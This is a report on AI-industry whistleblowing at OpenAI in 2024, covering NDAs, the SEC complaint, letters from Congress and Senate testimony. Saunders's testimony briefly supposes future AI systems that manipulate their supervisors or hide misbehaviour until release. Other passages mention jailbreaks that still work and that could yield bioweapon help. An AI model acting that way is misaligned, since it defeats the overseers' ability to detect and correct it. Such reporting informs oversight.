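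Newton himself replied on the signers' behalf that their agreements forbade them to say more. But people with nothing to reveal could say the same, and outsiders cannot tell the difference. Still, an employee can reasonably want the right to warn before having anything to warn about, as Nanda did. The lack of detail therefore weakens the accusation that OpenAI was reckless more than it weakens the case for the principles.

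Kokotajlo's one allegation has since gained support. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises an investigation that the *New Yorker* published in April 2026, based on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. Its reporters found that Microsoft did test GPT-4 through Bing in India in 2022 and bypassed the joint board. They also reported that OpenAI had advised against the test but Microsoft went ahead. Bypassing the board broke a procedure that the two companies had agreed, but probably no law, so an employee who reported it to a regulator in 2022 would have fallen into the gap in whistleblower protection that the signers described.

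### The danger of disclosure

Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, criticized the fourth principle. He agreed that some form of whistleblower protection has to exist. But he thought that publishing a leading AI laboratory's confidential information could itself be dangerous, and that the letter would in effect give safety staff "carte blanche" to do so on their own judgement. He would have been satisfied with a narrower request for freedom to discuss risk without disclosing confidential material.

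He also worried about trust between colleagues. Staff at the leading laboratories had long talked publicly about AI destroying humanity, he wrote, and their leaders had supported this as long as nobody gave away secrets. If safety researchers claimed a right to break confidence, product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings.

Amanda Askell of Anthropic answered from experience that colleagues had asked her about ethical problems before launches, knowing she might delay or stop a launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Her answer addresses only part of Achiam's point, since she was describing objections made inside the company and he was worried about what people might publish afterwards.

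"Carte blanche" is an exaggeration, because the signers accepted that staff should try an adequate process first. But Achiam could have made a stronger case from the letter's wording. In June 2024 OpenAI had no process that met the signers' description, so under the last sentence of the fourth principle its staff could have gone to the public immediately. Saunders defines a risk-related concern as an argument that a system is causing or could cause harm. Unlike the Whistleblower Protection Act, this definition does not require the harm to be serious or the belief to be reasonable. He also wants companies not to punish people who go public "claiming the process has failed", which lets the employee judge whether it has.

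The exception for trade secrets also has a gap. A method of jailbreaking a model so that it helps with a biological weapon would do little to help a competitor copy the model, so it might not count as a trade secret under Saunders's definition, even though publishing it would be very dangerous. The signers' only safeguard against this was the fourth principle's general advice to avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. Saunders concedes that the principles are not fully precise and that anyone putting them into practice would have to work out the details.

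Mowshowitz supported the first three principles but thought the fourth went too far, because no company could credibly promise not to retaliate and the threat of leaks would do a lot of damage. He preferred to rely on people's willingness to break the rules in an extreme case and accept the consequences. But few employees can bear those consequences, and the public would hear only from those who could. Mowshowitz did think it highly reasonable to ask companies at least not to sue or blacklist people who sound the alarm. He also saw that the fourth principle would press companies to build a good reporting process, which OpenAI was unlikely to do unless it would suffer for failing to. Under the letter's terms, a company that built one would regain most of its secrecy.

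### OpenAI's own channels

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported that the company also pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline" and to a Safety and Security Committee led by directors and the company's own safety leaders. The hotline had started in April 2024, according to AIWI, and the committee in late May.

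Hilton had anticipated this defence when he wrote that there might be no anonymous way to report anything short of a crime. The policy that OpenAI (2024) published that October met some of the signers' requests. It offered an anonymous line, barred staff from trying to identify its users, and prohibited retaliation for concerns raised in good faith. It also allowed reports to any government agency that enforces laws or regulations. But it provided no independent organisation, and its entry on AI safety covered only violations of laws, regulations or company policies. OpenAI referred concerns about business decisions, including product launches, to "the appropriate teams" responsible for the subject. A researcher who thought a lawful launch was dangerous might therefore have to complain to the people who had planned it.

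OpenAI later changed this. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) tells staff to speak up about anything that "could create a serious health or safety risk" to customers, society or the company, whether or not it breaks a rule. AIWI still doubts that the policy's protection against retaliation is legally binding, and finds it unclear how independent the investigations are from the company's lawyers and executives.

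OpenAI was nevertheless ahead of its competitors in making its whistleblowing policy public. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, Anthropic and xAI said they had policies but kept them private (*Indicator Whistleblowing policies*, 2025).

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher on OpenAI's superalignment team, had already taken a safety concern to the board under his own name. In April 2024, Woo and Palazzolo reported in The Information that OpenAI had fired him and another researcher for allegedly leaking information. He gave his own account in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, released on the same day as the letter.

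He said that in 2023 he wrote an internal memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing model weights or key algorithms. Colleagues and some of the leadership mostly called it helpful. A few weeks later the company suffered a major security incident, and he sent the memo to a couple of board members. The board pressed the executives about security, and human resources gave him a formal warning. He said an official there told him it was racist to worry about Chinese espionage.

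Months later a lawyer questioned him about his views on AGI, whether he and his team were loyal to the company, and what he had done while the board was trying to remove Altman. He was one of the few employees who had not signed a letter demanding that the board resign. OpenAI then searched his files and found what it called the leak, a document of safety ideas that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment. He said this was normal practice and that he had removed the sensitive parts. When he asked what was confidential in it, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028, although the company had already publicly announced a four-year plan for superalignment. OpenAI also accused him of not being forthcoming during the investigation. By his account, OpenAI told him the security memo was the reason it was firing him instead of giving him a warning.

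OpenAI did not respond when Transformer asked about this for *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. A month later, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), the company told the *New York Times* that it appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised and that this "did not lead to his separation". That contradicts his account unless OpenAI distinguished the concerns from his decision to take them to the board. Patel suggested to Aschenbrenner that he had gone outside the chain of command, but added that this was a strange complaint, since the board's job was to check whether the company was following its mission.

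The *New York Times* linked the memo to an incident in early 2023, when a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details of the company's technology from staff discussions. According to CryptoSlate, OpenAI answered that it had dealt with that incident and told the board about it before Aschenbrenner joined. But Aschenbrenner described an incident that happened after he had joined and written the memo. A footnote to Patel's transcript corrects an earlier link to the wrong incident without identifying the right one. OpenAI may therefore have been answering a claim he did not make.

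Aschenbrenner also refused to sign the exit papers, which cost him equity worth close to a million dollars. OpenAI had dismissed him just before his cliff, the date an employee's first equity vests, so the company was offering him equity he had not yet earned. That offer was much closer to ordinary severance pay than to the threat Kokotajlo faced.

Even if his account is fully accurate, his claim under California's whistleblower law would probably have been weak, because poor security against foreign spies is not obviously illegal. An anonymous channel for reporting to the board might not have protected him either, because he had already shown the memo to colleagues and executives under his own name.

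## July and August 2024: the SEC complaint and the first letters from Congress

In June 2024, one or more current or former OpenAI employees complained anonymously to the SEC that the company's agreements broke federal law. Stephen Kohn, a Washington lawyer whose firm specialises in whistleblower cases, filed the complaint for them. In *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn*, Kohn (2024) wrote that he had asked for a full investigation of the agreements and of any misconduct they might have deterred employees from disclosing. On 1 July he sent a seven-page follow-up letter to Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair.

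The SEC could demand documents from OpenAI and fine it, so the complaint had more force than a public appeal. But the agency enforces securities law, and OpenAI had no publicly traded shares.

### Why the rule might reach a private company

Dodd-Frank protects and rewards whistleblowers, but a company could defeat those provisions by having its employees sign away the right to talk to the SEC. The SEC therefore made Rule 21F-17, reproduced in eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, which provides that "no person may take any action to impede an individual from communicating directly" with SEC staff about a possible securities violation. Impeding includes enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement, with an exception for confidentiality between lawyers and their clients.

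A company can break this rule without having defrauded anyone, because the obstruction itself is the offence. The rule's wording doesn't limit it to publicly traded companies. Securities law covers private companies when they raise money, so a start-up that lies to investors in a funding round may commit securities fraud. OpenAI had raised billions of dollars from investors and arranged sales of its employees' units, so its staff could well have had something to report to the SEC.

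The SEC had already used the rule against a private company. In September 2023, it announced that Monolith Resources, a Nebraska energy and technology company, would pay $225,000 over its separation agreements (SEC, 2023). Monolith had only 236 employees, according to the law firm alert *Think Because You Are a Private Company*. Its agreements expressly allowed departing staff to file claims with government agencies, but made them give up any money they might recover. The SEC treated the loss of that money as an obstacle to reporting.

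Monolith settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no judge tested the SEC's reading of the rule. Proskauer's *SDNY Confidentiality Agreement Impeded Investors from Whistleblowing* describes a case against Collector's Coffee, an online auction platform for sports memorabilia, in which a judge did apply the rule. The company had made investors promise not to talk to the SEC and then tried to enforce that promise.

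The title of National Law Review's *Does SEC's Jurisdiction Really Extend to Any Person* suggests that some lawyers still doubt the SEC's authority is as broad as the words "no person". An agency cannot give itself powers Congress did not grant. But this objection would help a private individual with no connection to the securities business more than a company that sells investments and employs the likely witnesses.

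### The four allegations

Law360 posted the letter to Gensler. In it, Kohn listed four kinds of illegal term in OpenAI's agreements and cited earlier SEC cases for each.

| Alleged term | How it could deter a report to the SEC | Companies in the cases cited |
|---|---|---|
| Nondisparagement clause with no exemption for reports to the SEC | Accusing the company of fraud would breach the contract | Brink's |
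| Company consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities | The employee would have to tell the company she planned to report it | KBR, BlueLinx, Guggenheim, Brink's |
| Ban on disclosing the agreement itself | The SEC might never see the illegal terms | J.P. Morgan |
| Waiver of whistleblower awards | The employee would take the risk without the reward | BlueLinx, Health Net, BlackRock, HomeStreet, Gaia |

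The consent requirement was probably the most serious, because the SEC accepts anonymous reports and an employee who must ask permission first cannot stay anonymous. The waiver of awards also mattered to people who could lose a lot of equity. Under Dodd-Frank, whistleblowers receive 10 to 30 percent of the penalties in a successful case if the penalties exceed $1 million. A $20 million penalty would mean an award of $2 million to $6 million, enough to replace vested units like Kokotajlo's.

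Kohn anticipated that OpenAI would defend itself by saying it had already begun changing its exit papers. In 2015, in its first case of this kind, the SEC penalised the contractor KBR over a confidentiality statement that KBR had written before Dodd-Frank existed, even though KBR agreed to correct the wording and contact employees who had signed it since August 2011. Kohn's own firm had brought the complaint against KBR.

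The whistleblowers attached OpenAI's agreements to their complaint but kept the filing confidential, so outsiders could check only some of the allegations. The papers Piper obtained in May had already shown a lifelong ban on criticism and a ban on mentioning the agreement. The public had only the complainants' account of the consent requirement and the waiver of awards.

Kohn also made some weaker arguments. He cited a criminal statute that carries up to ten years in prison for deliberately harming someone for giving law enforcement truthful information about a federal offence. That statute is hard to apply to a contract that people sign before they report anything. He also argued that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required the SEC to act. The order told agencies to enforce existing law, which could make the case more urgent but could not extend Rule 21F-17 to new subjects.

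Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024) sets out what the whistleblowers wanted the SEC to do:

- make OpenAI hand over every contract containing a nondisclosure agreement for inspection;
- make it tell all past and current employees about its violations and about their right to report to the SEC;
- fine it for each improper agreement;
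- direct it to correct the culture of secrecy that the agreements had created.

The contracts for inspection included those with investors, Shah reported for Reuters in *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements*. Notifying employees might have mattered more than the fine, because those who still believed their old contracts would have learned that they could safely contact the SEC. A fine the size of J.P. Morgan's $18 million penalty in January 2024 would have been about 0.02 percent of OpenAI's $86 billion valuation.

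### How the letter reached the press

The Washington Post (2024) published the story on 13 July after obtaining the letter from Senator Grassley's office. *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reported that the whistleblowers had given his office a copy. Kohn's firm said the letter was leaked, but Grassley's staff openly shared it with the Associated Press and Reuters. Grassley said in a statement that OpenAI's practices appeared to have "a chilling effect on whistleblowers' right to speak up" and that its agreements had to change.

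Grassley helped make the complaint public almost three weeks before he wrote to Altman. The OpenAI whistleblowers probably chose him because he was already known for defending whistleblowers.

OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong replied that the company's whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures. She added that OpenAI had already changed its departure process to remove nondisparagement terms. Her reply answered only part of the complaint, because removing those terms would not remove a consent requirement from the confidentiality agreements that employees signed on joining, or restore their right to an award. Outsiders also could not compare the policy with the contracts, because OpenAI did not publish the policy until October.

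### No public action by the SEC

Kohn told the Post that the SEC had responded to the complaint. An SEC representative told Business Insider that the agency "does not comment on the existence or nonexistence of a possible whistleblower submission" (*Read the letter OpenAI whistleblowers sent to the SEC*, 2024).

There is no public record that the SEC opened an investigation into these agreements, fined OpenAI over them or ordered it to notify its staff. The SEC investigates in private and can close a case without announcing it, so it may still have investigated. It may have decided that OpenAI's own changes were enough, although it had penalised KBR and Monolith even after they took steps to repair the damage. Former employees never got a public ruling on whether their contracts had been illegal.

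A fine alone might not have changed much. Chris Baker, a San Francisco lawyer who had won a $27 million settlement for Google employees over confidentiality agreements, told the Post that employers sometimes risk lawsuits because they consider leaks far more expensive.

### Dangers that are not securities violations

Kohn urged Gensler to act partly because advanced AI might threaten humanity. But Rule 21F-17 protects only communication with the SEC about possible securities law violations. A contract that allowed those reports and forbade all other disclosures could comply with the rule.

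On 12 July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed GPT-4o's safety tests into a week to meet a May launch date, despite employees' concerns and a pledge the company had made to the White House in July 2023. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The pledge was voluntary, so breaking it would not in itself have been illegal.

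To take this to the SEC, an employee would have had to argue that OpenAI had misled investors about its testing. Frances Haugen had made that kind of complaint about Facebook. But Facebook was publicly traded and regularly published statements to shareholders, which she could compare with internal documents. A safety researcher at OpenAI might not know what the company had told its investors in private.

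An employee with a valid securities case could also lose protection by reporting it internally first. The Supreme Court ruled in *Digital Realty* that Dodd-Frank does not protect people from retaliation if they report only inside the company, so an employee fired after telling her manager would have no Dodd-Frank claim unless she had already contacted the SEC. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) warns AI workers about this ruling because companies usually encourage staff to start with internal reports.

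Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024) reports Kohn's advice that the safest way to report AI safety concerns is an anonymous complaint to the SEC or the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives markets. Both agencies could offer anonymity and possibly a reward, but neither was responsible for deciding whether an AI model was safe to release.

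### Five senators and OpenAI's first answers

Eight members of Congress wrote to Altman in the eighteen days from 22 July to 8 August.

| Date | Senders | Questions about employees | Other questions | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Senators Schatz, Luján, Welch, Warner and King | Nondisparagement, tender offers, internal reporting | Spending on safety research, cybersecurity, outside testing | 13 August |
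| 1 August | Senator Grassley | Wording of agreements, requests to contact authorities | SEC investigations | 15 August |
| 8 August | Senator Warren and Representative Trahan | Use of the hotline, conflicts between handbook and contracts | Safety reviews, Altman's investments | 22 August |

Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, led the first group, four Democrats and an independent. Schatz and his colleagues (2024) asked twelve questions, mostly about how OpenAI tested and secured its models. They cited press reports for their concerns, including Piper's second article for a question about nondisparagement agreements. Those agreements were one part of the group's broader concern about safety.

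The senators also asked OpenAI to remove any other contract terms it could use to punish critics, such as its power to exclude people from tender offers. OpenAI had told staff in June that it would treat current and former employees equally in these sales, but it could change that practice more easily than a contract. The senators also noted that OpenAI's code of conduct required its suppliers to protect whistleblowers and forbid retaliation, and asked whether OpenAI did the same.

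Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July. According to NDTV, he said the company would not enforce nondisparagement agreements against current or former employees, except where the agreement was mutual. He also repeated a promise to devote 20 percent of the company's computing resources to safety research over several years. According to a letter Warren and Trahan sent a week later, Kwon also wrote that OpenAI's handbook prohibited retaliation and allowed reports to any government agency, and that the company had sent former and current employees a further message and updated its documents in July.

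That timing suggests the SEC complaint or the calls from Congress had some effect, since OpenAI had already announced its main changes in May. But the company could also have been finishing work it had begun then.

On 1 August, OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said publicly that the company had voided nondisparagement provisions "for all current and former employees", and Altman made much the same claim on X. Neither statement, as quoted in the Portland Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024), mentioned the mutual agreements that Kwon had made an exception for the day before.

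### Grassley's three questions

Grassley sent his own letter on 1 August 2024. His staff had already spoken to OpenAI's staff on 19 and 29 July and asked for records. His spokesperson told the Post that the company had not provided them. He now asked for written answers by 15 August to three questions:

1. Had OpenAI removed the restrictive provisions from its employment, severance, nondisparagement and nondisclosure agreements? If so, he wanted copies of the new versions.
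2. How many requests had employees made since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and had OpenAI allowed each disclosure?
3. How many SEC investigations had OpenAI faced since 2023, and on what basis and with what outcome?

The second question tested the allegation about company consent. Any record of such requests would have indicated that employees believed they needed OpenAI's permission. Zero requests would have been harder to interpret, because employees might have been too afraid of revealing their plans to ask. The answer to the third question might have revealed whether the SEC was acting on the complaint, which the agency would not say.

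Bourgeois and Altman publicly gave the assurances about nondisparagement the same day. Altman also said OpenAI wanted employees to "feel comfortable" raising concerns. Their statements did not include the contracts or numbers Grassley had requested.

Grassley had little power to compel an answer. He signed the letter as ranking member of the Senate Budget Committee, the minority party's most senior member on it. The committee has no special responsibility for AI or securities, and a ranking member cannot normally issue a subpoena alone. His request was backed mainly by publicity and his long record on whistleblower protection.

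### Grassley's earlier campaign against nondisclosure agreements

Grassley told Altman, "For over a decade, I've sounded the alarm about restrictive NDAs." His work on the issue goes back further, to 1988, when he introduced what became known as the anti-gag provision, according to his letter to the Justice Department's inspector general (Grassley, 2014). The provision barred the government from spending money to enforce nondisclosure agreements that obstructed people's right to communicate with Congress. Congress included a version of it in every annual spending law through March 2013.

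In 2012 Grassley worked with Senator Daniel Akaka to make the provision permanent. The permanent version requires federal nondisclosure agreements to state that whistleblower rights still apply. The required statement includes the phrase "substantial and specific danger", which Grassley later used in his AI bill.

Many agencies ignored the requirement. Grassley complained in 2014 that the inspector general's office, which was supposed to help enforce whistleblower law, was using a form without the statement and threatening employees who violated the form's terms. Later that year he released a survey of the fifteen executive departments. According to Whistleblower Network News' *Report Reveals Federal Agencies Non-Disclosure Policies Violate the WEPA*, only the Treasury could document that it had complied with the law, and eight others could document only partial compliance.

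He continued to pursue the issue under presidents of both parties. In a September 2017 letter, Grassley (2017) objected that the FBI had refused to cooperate with another federal agency's investigation until that agency signed nondisclosure agreements. The agency then gave Congress heavily redacted interview transcripts. On 11 March 2024, two months before Piper's first report, Grassley (2024) wrote to inspectors general at agencies including Amtrak and the Federal Reserve about agreements without the required statement. He cited eleven letters he had sent on whistleblower matters since April 2023, some with colleagues.

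This is strong evidence that Grassley's interest in NDAs did not begin with OpenAI. However, the earlier cases he cited to Altman all involved the government, where a requirement he had written already made federal agencies state in their agreements that whistleblower rights came first. OpenAI gave him a prominent example of a similar problem among private AI companies, which had no such general duty. His letter to Altman cites the open letter, the SEC complaint and two Post articles, so the events of that summer clearly helped draw his attention to AI.

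Grassley later raised concerns about nondisclosure agreements outside AI safety as well. In April 2025, a month before he introduced his bill, he wrote to Meta about claims by former employee Sarah Wynn-Williams. She alleged that her severance agreement had made her give up any SEC award, according to Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Senator Presses Meta on Alleged Use of NDAs to Muzzle Whistleblowers* (2025). That was one of the four terms that the whistleblowers had attributed to OpenAI. In June 2026, Grassley (2026) wrote about the anti-gag provision again, in response to a proposed nondisclosure agreement for the whole federal government.

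### Warren and Trahan's letter

Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan (2024), both Democrats from Massachusetts, went further than Grassley in suggesting that Congress might act. They asked for information to help them decide "whether Congressional intervention is necessary" to protect people who warn of harm from AI. They mentioned earlier whistleblower bills on COVID-19, the Federal Trade Commission and the SEC, so they too were interested in the subject before OpenAI's agreements became public.

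Their most useful legal question was which document governed if the employee handbook conflicted with an employee's severance or nondisclosure agreement. Kwon had given an assurance that the handbook allowed reports to the government, but an employee who made one might still be sued under the contract she had signed. The question also applied to Wong's earlier reply, which had relied on a company policy to answer allegations about contracts.

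Warren and Trahan also wanted evidence that the anonymous hotline worked. They asked how many reports it had received, how many had reached the board, and whether OpenAI had disciplined anyone who used it. They noted that employees appeared to have aired their safety concerns publicly only after a product was on sale. Warnings at that point could still help users but were too late to influence the launch.

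Warren and Trahan also wrote that Microsoft, after first denying it, had confirmed testing GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval. This supported one of the few specific allegations that signers of the open letter had made, only weeks earlier. Citing the test, Warren and Trahan asked when OpenAI let a product bypass safety review, and whether the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, would be able to delay a release.

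Much of the rest concerned Altman's investments, which they valued at $2.8 billion or more. They argued that these investments, some of them in companies that did business with OpenAI, gave him a further reason to release products quickly. This concern broadened the inquiry well beyond employment contracts, but it also explained why they did not want to leave whistleblower protection to the company's leaders.

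### What OpenAI changed in its policy

The policy OpenAI published in October 2024 addressed the allegation about reports to federal authorities more directly than the company's replies that summer. It listed the SEC among the agencies that staff could give documents and other information to. It did not mention Congress, although the whistleblowers had given their letter to Congress.

In the January 2026 version of its policy, OpenAI added "legislative authorities such as Congress" to the outside bodies that employees may contact. It also stated that employees "do not need to notify OpenAI in advance", rejecting the consent requirement that the whistleblowers had alleged. The policy's main text does not mention whistleblower awards. OpenAI may have removed any waiver of those awards when it updated its contracts in July 2024, but a former employee could not learn that from the policy.

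In the new version, AI safety is a separate subject for internal reports. Examples include failure to follow the company's Preparedness Framework and gaps in the process for launching a model. A tester who thought a week was too short to examine GPT-4o would now have a clear place to complain. The compliance team would review her concern with experts and could pass it to senior leaders or a board committee, or conclude that the right people had already considered it. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation.

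AIWI had criticised the earlier policy and found that the new one significantly or partly addressed eight of its thirteen recommendations. OpenAI told the group that it had begun the revision before receiving them. The policy names California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, a 2025 law that gives some AI workers whistleblower protection and probably also influenced the revision. AIWI noted that the policy still did not promise some of the law's requirements, such as monthly updates to people who report a danger and quarterly reports to the company's directors.

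When it announced the new policy, OpenAI (2026) said its confidentiality agreements still barred current and former employees from publishing trade secrets, even about safety, subject to their right to make protected disclosures. The law determines which disclosures are protected, and according to The Information, OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against laws that would protect more of them, arguing that such laws could expose trade secrets.

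## September 2024: former insiders testify to the Senate

Over the summer of 2024, members of Congress questioned OpenAI by letter and received partial answers. On 17 September, the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law questioned people who had worked inside AI companies, in public and under oath. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, was its ranking member.

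The subcommittee had already held five hearings on AI in that two-year Congress, according to the senators' announcement (Publicnow, 2024). Blumenthal and Hawley's draft framework for an AI law proposed licences for companies developing high-risk systems and an independent body to oversee them. Altman had testified at an earlier hearing. Hawley said such executives always seemed to have "a very significant financial interest in what they're saying", and he hoped that former insiders would test the executives' promises (Hendrix, 2024).

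The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024) lists four witnesses:

- Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, had served on OpenAI's nonprofit board from 2021 until November 2023, when Altman returned as chief executive.
- William Saunders, who had signed the open letter in June, worked at OpenAI for three years on the team that became superalignment. He resigned in February 2024.
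- Margaret Mitchell had started Google's Ethical AI team and was now chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. She spoke in a personal capacity.
- David Evan Harris had worked on election interference and responsible AI at Facebook and its parent company Meta from 2018 to 2023, and had since helped to write two California bills on election deepfakes.

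None of them spoke for a company, so OpenAI had nobody there to dispute what they said about it.

### Saunders on security and testing

In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), Saunders told the senators that OpenAI had not made security a priority while he worked there. He said that for long periods, vulnerabilities would have let him "or hundreds of other engineers" bypass the access controls and steal the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4.

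Someone who steals a model by copying its weights can run it without the owner's safeguards, and the owner cannot get it back. If Saunders was right, a foreign intelligence service would have needed only one willing engineer out of hundreds, or perhaps one engineer's stolen login. Grassley's bill would later treat such a lapse as an AI security vulnerability if it could let a foreign entity acquire the technology.

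Saunders's testimony supports Aschenbrenner's claim, made three months earlier, that OpenAI's security was too weak to keep spies out. The two accounts are not fully independent, because both men had worked on superalignment and may have seen the same weaknesses. Saunders did not describe the flaws or say when OpenAI fixed them, and no senator asked. But he was under oath and describing his own access.

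Saunders also testified that OpenAI had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor" in testing its models for dangerous abilities. When Blumenthal later asked what the company rewarded, Saunders said that OpenAI would tell customers when a product would ship before deciding how much safety work to do, which left that work subject to office politics. He said security suffered too, because the company wanted to maintain what it called research velocity and was reluctant to adopt a more secure system if it made extra work for researchers or slowed them down.

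As an example of what rushed tests might miss, Saunders cited o1, a model OpenAI had announced a few days before the hearing. He said it was the first to show steps towards a biological weapons risk, because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. He credited OpenAI with pioneering some of this testing, but feared it would miss a dangerous ability in a later model. He did not claim that it had already missed one. He had left before the GPT-4o launch, so he had no first-hand knowledge of it.

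Saunders thought it plausible that someone would build AGI within three years. At the end of the hearing, he estimated at least a 10 percent chance of something "catastrophically dangerous" in about that time, and said many people inside OpenAI talked in similar terms. His old team was supposed to work out how to control systems that might manipulate their supervisors or hide misbehaviour until after release. The team had to "figure it out as we went along", he wrote. It no longer existed, because its leaders and many key researchers had resigned after struggling to get resources.

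He then told the senators that to speak up, insiders would need "a clear point of contact, and legal protections for whistleblowing employees". He also wanted outside testing before and after release, with shared results, and an independent oversight organisation like the one in Blumenthal and Hawley's framework.

Saunders attached the June open letter to his testimony as an appendix, and Blumenthal entered all the written statements into the hearing record. The letter had called for promises from companies, but by September Saunders was asking Congress for legal protection. At the hearing he spoke only of contacts within government, not of going public, which the letter's fourth principle would have allowed.

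Harris gave the senators a reason to prefer a law to promises. He said that in 2018 Facebook set out to show users fewer viral videos and more posts from friends and family, and TikTok took the audience for viral videos. Facebook and Instagram were now trying to win that audience back with similar videos. He concluded that when one company tries to be responsible, a less responsible one fills the gap. The example fits product safety better than whistleblowing, because a company loses few customers by letting its staff talk to regulators. But Harris also said that companies had made little clear progress on their voluntary AI commitments to the White House, a criticism that applies to any promise nobody can enforce.

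### Toner's six proposals

*Written testimony of Helen Toner* (Toner, 2024) began with the gap between what people inside AI companies expected and what policymakers assumed. According to Toner, outsiders often treated AGI as science fiction or marketing, while many scientists at the leading companies thought they could build it in 10 or 20 years, and some in one to three. Many of these scientists also thought it could be extremely dangerous.

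She then gave three reasons not to leave safety to the companies. There was no agreed method for measuring an AI system's capabilities or risks. The techniques for making systems safe were immature, and she called the existing ones "bandaids". The companies were also under heavy pressure to raise billions of dollars and beat their competitors to market. As a result, she wrote, staff at some companies had to fit safety work in before a set launch date, when the companies should have waited until the system met a safety standard, and she asked the senators to imagine planning rocket launches that way.

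Companies often said it was too early to regulate because the science was young. Toner answered that they were releasing products to hundreds of millions of people anyway. She did not claim to know how soon AGI would come, and she proposed measures she thought would be useful whether or not it came soon.

| Proposal | Toner's reason |
|---|---|
| Make developers of high-stakes AI disclose their training data, tests, risk management and incidents | Companies know much more than the government, which needs the information to respond |
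| Fund research on measuring AI and making it safe | Poor understanding of the systems lies behind many of their risks |
| Support independent auditors, possibly with federal licences | Lawmakers otherwise depend on companies' own accounts, and auditors can examine secrets without publishing them |
| Strengthen whistleblower protection | Employees need clear legal channels for safety concerns that existing law does not cover |
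| Bring more technical experts into government | Slow hiring and thin budgets hold back the agencies that need them |
| Clarify who is liable for harm from AI | Developers would have a stronger reason to take care |

Her written testimony mentions whistleblower protection in only one sentence, but that protection would help the first and third proposals work. If a company left a failed test out of its public disclosures and hid it from its auditor, an employee who had seen the result might be the only person able to tell the government.

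Toner also rejected the argument that regulation would let China take the lead in AI. She wrote that China already regulated AI and faced serious economic problems, and that well-designed rules need not slow American companies. The argument about China is weak against whistleblower protection, because such a law does not limit what a company may build.

### What Toner could not discuss

In her written testimony, Toner said her time on OpenAI's board had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". Blumenthal asked what she had in mind and said he respected the limits on what she could discuss publicly.

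Toner answered with two events that the press had already reported. One was Microsoft's release of GPT-4 in India without approval from the joint deployment safety board, which she said had reached tens of thousands of users. The other was the hurried launch of GPT-4o, a day before a Google event that OpenAI knew might upstage it. She had left the board months before that launch, so she knew no more about it than other outsiders did.

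Hawley asked Toner to elaborate on her statement earlier that year that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. She agreed to say what she could "without breaching any confidentiality obligations", and said that one process she had in mind was the deployment safety board. She did not say what Altman had told the directors about it, or when.

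Hawley then read out Altman's earlier testimony that OpenAI tested every new system extensively and brought in outside experts before release. Toner said this could accurately describe the company's work, but she thought the important questions were how much testing was enough, who decided, and what incentives they had. Altman's description would fit a safety team that helped design a product from the start, but also one that received the finished product a couple of weeks before the deadline. She added that she was not referring to particular incidents at OpenAI.

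When Hawley asked whether OpenAI was doing enough to protect the public, she said it depended on how fast the company's research advanced, and that she had serious concerns if its most aggressive predictions were right.

These careful answers gave the senators little beyond what newspapers had already reported. Toner had served on the board that oversaw Altman, but she still had to work around a duty of confidentiality when she testified to the Senate about whether he had misled the board. The signers of the June letter had complained about this kind of restriction, though theirs came from employment contracts and hers from her board seat.

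### Blumenthal's question about whistleblowers

Much of the hearing concerned other subjects. John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, questioned Harris about watermarking, licensing and liability. Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota, asked about election deepfakes and about payment for journalists whose work trains AI models. Alex Padilla, a Democrat from California, asked the witnesses' opinion of a new agreement that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Blumenthal discussed sexual images of children and models whose weights anyone can download.

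Blumenthal quoted Jan Leike, who had written on resigning from OpenAI that his disagreement with its leaders over the company's priorities had reached "a breaking point", and asked whether the witnesses shared his concerns. Saunders, who had worked under Leike for much of his time at OpenAI, said the company was not ready for models that could help novices make biological weapons or carry out unprecedented cyberattacks. He said it would first have to secure such models against theft and prevent jailbreaking, which still worked on every AI system. Mitchell agreed with Leike and said companies like to be able to tell senators they have responsible AI teams, but usually leave those teams "out of the room" when they make critical decisions.

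After Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, asked about privacy and AI agents, Blumenthal noted that several witnesses had mentioned whistleblowers. He invited them to say more, and three did.

Saunders began with OpenAI's exit agreement and the threat to equity. He said the company gave the agreement to every departing employee, although at least one has said he never received it. Saunders said the discovery had made him aware of the legal position of employees who want to talk about problems.

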